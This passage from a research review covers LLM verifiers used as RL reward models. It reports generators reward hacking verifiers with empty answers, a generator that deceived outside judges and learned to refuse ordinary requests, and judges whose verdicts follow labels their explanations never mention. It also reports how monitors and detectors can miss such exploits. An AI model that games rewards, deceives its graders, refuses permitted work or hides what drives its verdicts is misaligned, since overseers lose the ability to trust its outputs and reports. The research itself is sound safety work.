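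The generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in only two. In six further runs with two patterns each, the researchers recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct. They had chosen each pair so that either acceptance rate or frequency alone would give the wrong prediction.

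Acceptance rate still helps identify which patterns are at risk at all. In the 24 runs of the core experiment, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher acceptance rate than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and higher exposure 97.4% of the time. The verifier's overall accuracy was no help, as exploitation tended to be more common with more accurate verifiers.

The researchers also retested the fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues. It was 97.9% accurate in this setting, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Yet on hard problems, generators exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's acceptance rate for one pattern from 13% to 63% and for another from 37% to 61%.

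All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting generator had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO helps explain why. Early in training, the vulnerable verifiers accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, so an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted over 60%, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An empty answer that fools the verifier therefore gets a larger advantage when the generator has few other ways to earn a reward.

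It isn't clear how well exposure predicts exploits outside these experiments, which used one small generator, integer-answer mathematics, runs of 300 steps and patterns that the researchers had planted. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later took over. Developers can measure exposure only for patterns they already know about. The deception that Liu and colleagues found emerged after at least 700 steps and combined several tactics, so a check of the starting generator would probably have missed it.

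### Training verifiers on empty answers

To make verifiers more robust, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. These sentences typically introduce a solution without giving one. The researchers added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give a verdict. The table shows how often three versions of the model accepted the ten empty responses.

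| Training | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary examples plus 20,000 truncated solutions | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary examples. The truncated solutions mattered more for the worst cases and barely affected agreement with people (kappa was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without). The test responses did not appear in the training data, so the verifier had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But these tests used fixed responses, and a generator in training might still find something else that the verifier wrongly accepts.

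Asking a verifier to reason before its verdict is not a reliable alternative. When Zhao and colleagues had untrained models reason five times and take a majority vote, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the prompt worked better for mathematics, since the verifier only had to compare the response with the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut acceptance on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where the verifier often needs the question to interpret the answer, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

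### Verdicts without explanations

The most robust verifiers in these mathematical tests gave only a verdict. Huang and colleagues trained a generator against xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier of this kind, and the rewards xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation of a smaller xVerify model either. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can influence a verifier's written reasoning and, through it, the verdict, which can't happen when the verifier writes nothing before its verdict.

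This seems to conflict with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where every verifier trained to grade without reasoning failed. But the tasks were very different, because xVerify compares a short answer with an answer key, while the verifiers in those experiments graded open-ended responses without a reference answer. Leaving out the explanation may be a good defence when a reference answer exists, but there is no evidence that it protects a verifier that has to judge quality.

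Huang and colleagues also combined verifiers with a rule-based program that checks each answer first and passes only the ones it rejects to the verifier. With the original verifier, this raised the generator's best average score from 55.0% to 57.3%, because the program had rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form. But the fine-tuned verifier collapsed in the same arrangement. Putting rules first doesn't protect against this kind of exploit, because an empty answer fails the program's check and goes straight to the verifier.

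### Blocking exploits and watching for new ones

When developers discover an exploit, they can add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first, and it exploited another one instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two, they blocked a pattern that the generator had not exploited first, and it exploited the same one as before.

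Newer verifiers may have fewer of these weaknesses. Of the 14 patterns, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one, but it accepted that one on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. Developers can also retrain the verifier as the generator changes, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did by alternating between training the verifier and training the generator.

Every verifier can be exploited somehow, so developers also need to notice when training goes wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the generator every 20 steps with both the training verifier and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a warning sign. A constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, so the stronger judge doesn't have to be perfectly accurate.

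In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, this check would have caught the failures of the verifiers without reasoning. It might have missed the deception, because the scores from the training verifier and from gpt-oss-120b rose together. The Llama generator fooled two outside judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI. A judge from another company might have noticed the deception, but exploits can also transfer between model families, as this one did from a Qwen verifier to OpenAI's models.

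Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the generator write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. A shrinking difference means the generator has learned to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's score had peaked.

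Researchers are also trying to automate the search for exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a verifier to study how they lead to reward hacking, and introduces a detector that looks for signs of it in the generator's responses. The planted biases give the detector a known target, but in practice a generator may find other biases. Liu and colleagues discovered by reading the responses that their generator had deceived gpt-oss-120b, and even a small sample would have shown that the generator was refusing ordinary requests.

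## Can a reader rely on the explanation?

An explanation can be true of the work, reflect what produced the verdict, and help a person judge the work better, but it can also do some of these without the others. Suppose a verifier rejects the cable-bill solution and points to the missing "each". The error is real, but the verifier may have rejected the solution because it was short and found the error only while generating the explanation. The explanation would then be unfaithful, although a reader could still use it to confirm that the solution is wrong.

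The rewards described so far mostly address whether an explanation is true. Revision rewards address how useful it is to a generator, not to a person. None of the rewards directly tests faithfulness.

### True but incomplete reasons

A true explanation can still mislead by leaving something out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of denied requests, including requests that a system denied for several reasons. An explanation that gives only one of the reasons is true, but a person who fixes only that problem will get another refusal. Similarly, if a verifier reports only one of two fatal errors in a proof, the proof will still be invalid after that error is fixed.

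Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations of such denials for whether the stated reasons were true, and gave 84–89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings only weakly predicted which explanations would work if someone followed them. A working explanation got a higher truth rating than a failing one only 56–62% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. On this rating, working explanations scored higher than failing ones 97% of the time for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B.

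A meta-verifier might therefore do better if developers prompted it to judge whether fixing the named flaws would make the work correct. The weak result for Qwen shows that they would first have to test the meta-verifier on cases with known outcomes.

### Editing the evidence

Sun and colleagues tested whether their verifiers' explanations depend on the evidence they cite. They made a small edit to one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. In the question about light's travel time, for example, such an edit could correct Response B's unit conversion. They measured how often the explanation's assessment of the issue changed to reflect the edit, and how often the explanation still contained a claim that the edit had made false. The table shows the percentages without and with DECERT, their method for training on explanation quality.

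| Verifier | Updated its assessment | Repeated an outdated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 → 88.9 | 34.0 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 → 93.4 | 30.5 → 7.3 |

The first two figures for Qwen add up to 117.7%. If both cover the same pairs, at least 17.7% of its explanations both updated the assessment and repeated the outdated claim. With DECERT, at most 7.3% of explanations repeated an outdated claim, so the overlap can be no larger than that.

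The test shows that the explanations depend on the text instead of following a template. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they reflect the model's internal decision. A verifier that always picks the longer response could still describe the corrected conversion accurately. To detect that, researchers have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as length, and see whether the verdict changes without the explanation mentioning it.

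### Verdicts that depend on unmentioned labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on six general-purpose models prompted to act as verifiers. The researchers used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing. They gave the two responses in each pair invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the responses.

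The table gives results for five of the models. "Effect" is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the first response when that response had the newer date than when it had the older one. "Mentioned" is the percentage of explanations that referred to the dates.

| Model | Factual: effect | Factual: mentioned | Creative: effect | Creative: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
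| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, showed the largest effect in creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them when judging factual answers but almost never when judging creative writing, where the dates affected their verdicts nearly as much. Labels that attributed a response to a person or a language model also influenced verdicts, and explanations almost never mentioned those labels.

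The models had to give their chosen response before their reason, so the explanations probably did not influence the verdict. A verifier that explains before it decides might do better. The experiment shows that an explanation can omit a decisive influence, but it does not measure how often this happens with trained verifiers, because none of the six models had gone through RL as a verifier.

An explanation can also shift towards misleading labels while the verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* found this by comparing judges' explanations of the same two summaries, with no labels and with misleading labels about which summary came from a language model. PBP (Proof-Before-Preference), which also reduced the effect of padding, made the judges less sensitive to labels. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. It then has to score and rank the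 summaries from these notes alone, and it can't edit them. This stops a judge from rewriting the evidence to fit its verdict, but a judge that favours one summary from the start can still choose quotations that support it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can test more directly whether reasoning affects an answer by interrupting it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with models that solve problems, not with verifiers. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. Their measure of causal importance is

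(1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where T is the number of reasoning tokens and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had practically settled on its answer before it started to reason.

They also measured whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. They removed the final answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once with the original question and once without. If the two predictions agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

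Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward based on the answer. During training, the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 kinds and its sufficiency fell on 17. On the puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On the others, reasoning raised final accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Reasoning therefore helped on some puzzles, but a reader couldn't tell which ones from the higher accuracy after training.

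A little SFT before RL greatly increased causal importance and sufficiency on eight kinds of puzzle where both scores had been close to zero. Causal importance ended at about 0.05 with RL alone and about 0.4 when the model first trained on 64 examples of reasoning from a stronger model. Sufficiency rose from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the RL reward also improved the reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone.

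The same test would work on a verifier by cutting off its explanation and asking for the verdict. The results could well be worse, because Yu and colleagues favoured puzzles with many possible answers, while a verifier often chooses between two and can more easily pick one immediately. The smaller FARE verifier's accuracy rose when it answered without explaining, which suggests many of its verdicts didn't need the explanation. But average accuracy can't show whether an explanation changed a particular verdict.

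An explanation can have high causal importance and still be false. If a verifier invents a flaw in a proof and rejects the proof because of it, an explanation citing that flaw is faithful to the verifier's reasoning but wrong about the proof.

### Rewarding steps that a program can check

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded individual steps as well as the answer. They also tested problem solvers, mainly on chess. They first used SFT on 10,000 examples to teach two models a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves, makes claims about each one, such as whether it captures a piece and how likely it is to win, and then picks a move. During RL, a program extracted these claims and compared them with a chess engine's analysis.

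The table compares SFT alone, SFT followed by RL that rewards only the move, and SFT followed by RL that also rewards the claims. "Consistent" is the percentage of positions where the model picked the move it had given the highest chance of winning. The last column is the average error in these stated chances, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Consistent (%) | Error in stated chances |
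|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 21.2 | 96.1 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4 | 72.1 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims | 53.6 | 97.8 | 22 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT | 21.5 | 97.8 | 35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward | 54.1 | 31.2 | 73 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims | 54.5 | 98.5 | 29 |

With the move reward alone, the Llama model found far more of the best moves, but its choice contradicted its analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Its stated chances were also less accurate than always answering 50%, which can never be off by more than 50 points. Rewarding the claims corrected both problems without reducing accuracy.

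Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model. After SFT, the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning 82.1% of the time. This fell to 62.1% after RL that rewarded only correct answers, and rose to 88.9% when they also rewarded correct arithmetic and consistency. Accuracy was about 76% with either reward.

A verifier's explanation could use a similar format when a program can check its claims, such as which tests a piece of code fails. But consistency between an explanation and a choice doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a model could pick its move first and then give that move the highest number.

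In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to tie explanations to checkable claims through the model's internal state. Their main experiments used models no larger than GPT-2 that describe code, judge proofs or comment on Go positions, rather than RL-trained verifiers or strong problem solvers. During training on code, an added classifier had to predict labels for the program, including its algorithm type and running time, from the model's internal values while the model processed the explanation.

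This training linked the model's internal values to the code labels, but its written explanations were often wrong. The measured link reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the training. For a program that sorts a list, the model gave the correct labels and then wrote that the code adds up a list. Its prose stated the correct running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

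The failure comes partly from the training data, which deliberately paired code with explanations of other code. Ananthula and Kumarappan then increased the weight of the classifier's objective up to 10,000-fold, but the explanations did not improve. The objective changed the model's internal values but did not reward what the model wrote, so they propose RL that checks the written text. Even if the right information can be found inside a verifier, its explanation may not convey it.

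### Useful explanations that aren't faithful

An explanation written after the verdict can still be useful if a reader can check its claims. If the explanation is that step 4 of a proof divides by zero, the reader can check step 4, even if something else led to the rejection. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the claims, or wants to predict how the verifier will judge other work. For example, a judge that favours anything dated 2025 could list only true strengths of the winning response, and a reader who confirmed them all wouldn't discover the bias.

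OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques of code, showed the limits of checkable critiques. Its more thorough critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Training can make text either easier to check or more persuasive. In OpenAI's 2024 work on prover-verifier games, a model learned to write solutions that a weaker verifier could check, and these solutions also became easier for people to check. In the same year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that models trained on human approval became better at convincing people of wrong answers.

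*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the second effect in ordinary preference training. The study used wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that model raters had accepted when shown no justification. When the raters read justifications from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SFT, they rejected 71.7% of these answers. After the model also went through DPO, they rejected only 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the writing more fluent and so removed cues that had revealed errors.

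### Do explanations help people judge?

Jain and colleagues tested a verifier's explanations on people. They trained the verifier to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

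They then gave different groups of people different parts of the verifier's output for these difficult sentences. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the verifier's verdict was correct and 61.5% when it was wrong. With only the search results and quoted evidence, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The evidence therefore helped when the verifier was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

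When people also saw the verifier's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 84–86% of the time on sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than people without help on sentences it had judged wrongly. Overall, the full explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how a persuasive explanation can be worse than none. Suppose it raises a reader's accuracy by 15 points when the verdict is right and lowers it by 20 when the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right with probability p, the average change is

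15p − 20(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 57%. At 60%, close to the verifier's accuracy on the difficult sentences, the gain is one point. At 90% it is 11.5 points, but the reader is still worse at catching the verifier's mistakes, which is often the reason for having a person check.

Showing people only the evidence also made the combined system more accurate. In that system, the verifier judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence.

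The benefit did not last into a later round, when the people had more practice and those working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences. Showing people the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full explanation with the verifier's confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast for people checking AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and model explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading answers to difficult questions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically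 significant.

### Arguments for and against

If one-sided explanations mislead people, showing both sides might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged four right and four wrong LLM answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. The explanations were for a problem solver's answers, not a verifier's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of right and wrong answers that each group accepted.

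| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rose with every type of explanation, and by as much with the full reasoning as with two-sided arguments. People who saw the two-sided version did accept wrong answers least often, at a rate 7.3 points below the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be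 due to chance.

Jain and colleagues tried a similar format, showing people two full outputs from their verifier, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This removed the harm from wrong verdicts but also the benefit from right ones, perhaps because people ignored both outputs. Jain and colleagues report that earlier work, including *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found the same trade-off, in which opposing explanations reduced misplaced trust but also made people trust correct outputs less.

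In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful most often, 83% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Rewarding a model for explanations that readers rate highly may therefore make the explanations more persuasive without making them more useful.

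### What the reader already knows

The benefit of an explanation also depends on how well the reader can judge without it. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The gap is about four judgments out of 152, so the justifications may have had no real effect. Model raters that answered without reasoning were right only 55.0% of the time on the same problems, and justifications raised this to 84.8%. An explanation that helps a weak model judge may therefore add little for a capable person.

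Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting justifications so that model raters could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding new information helped, but changing the style or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence didn't. For mathematics, they compared the solution with others sampled for the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. A verifier could likewise give the reader a recalculated figure or a quotation from a source, which would be useful even if the reader had no reason to trust its verdict.
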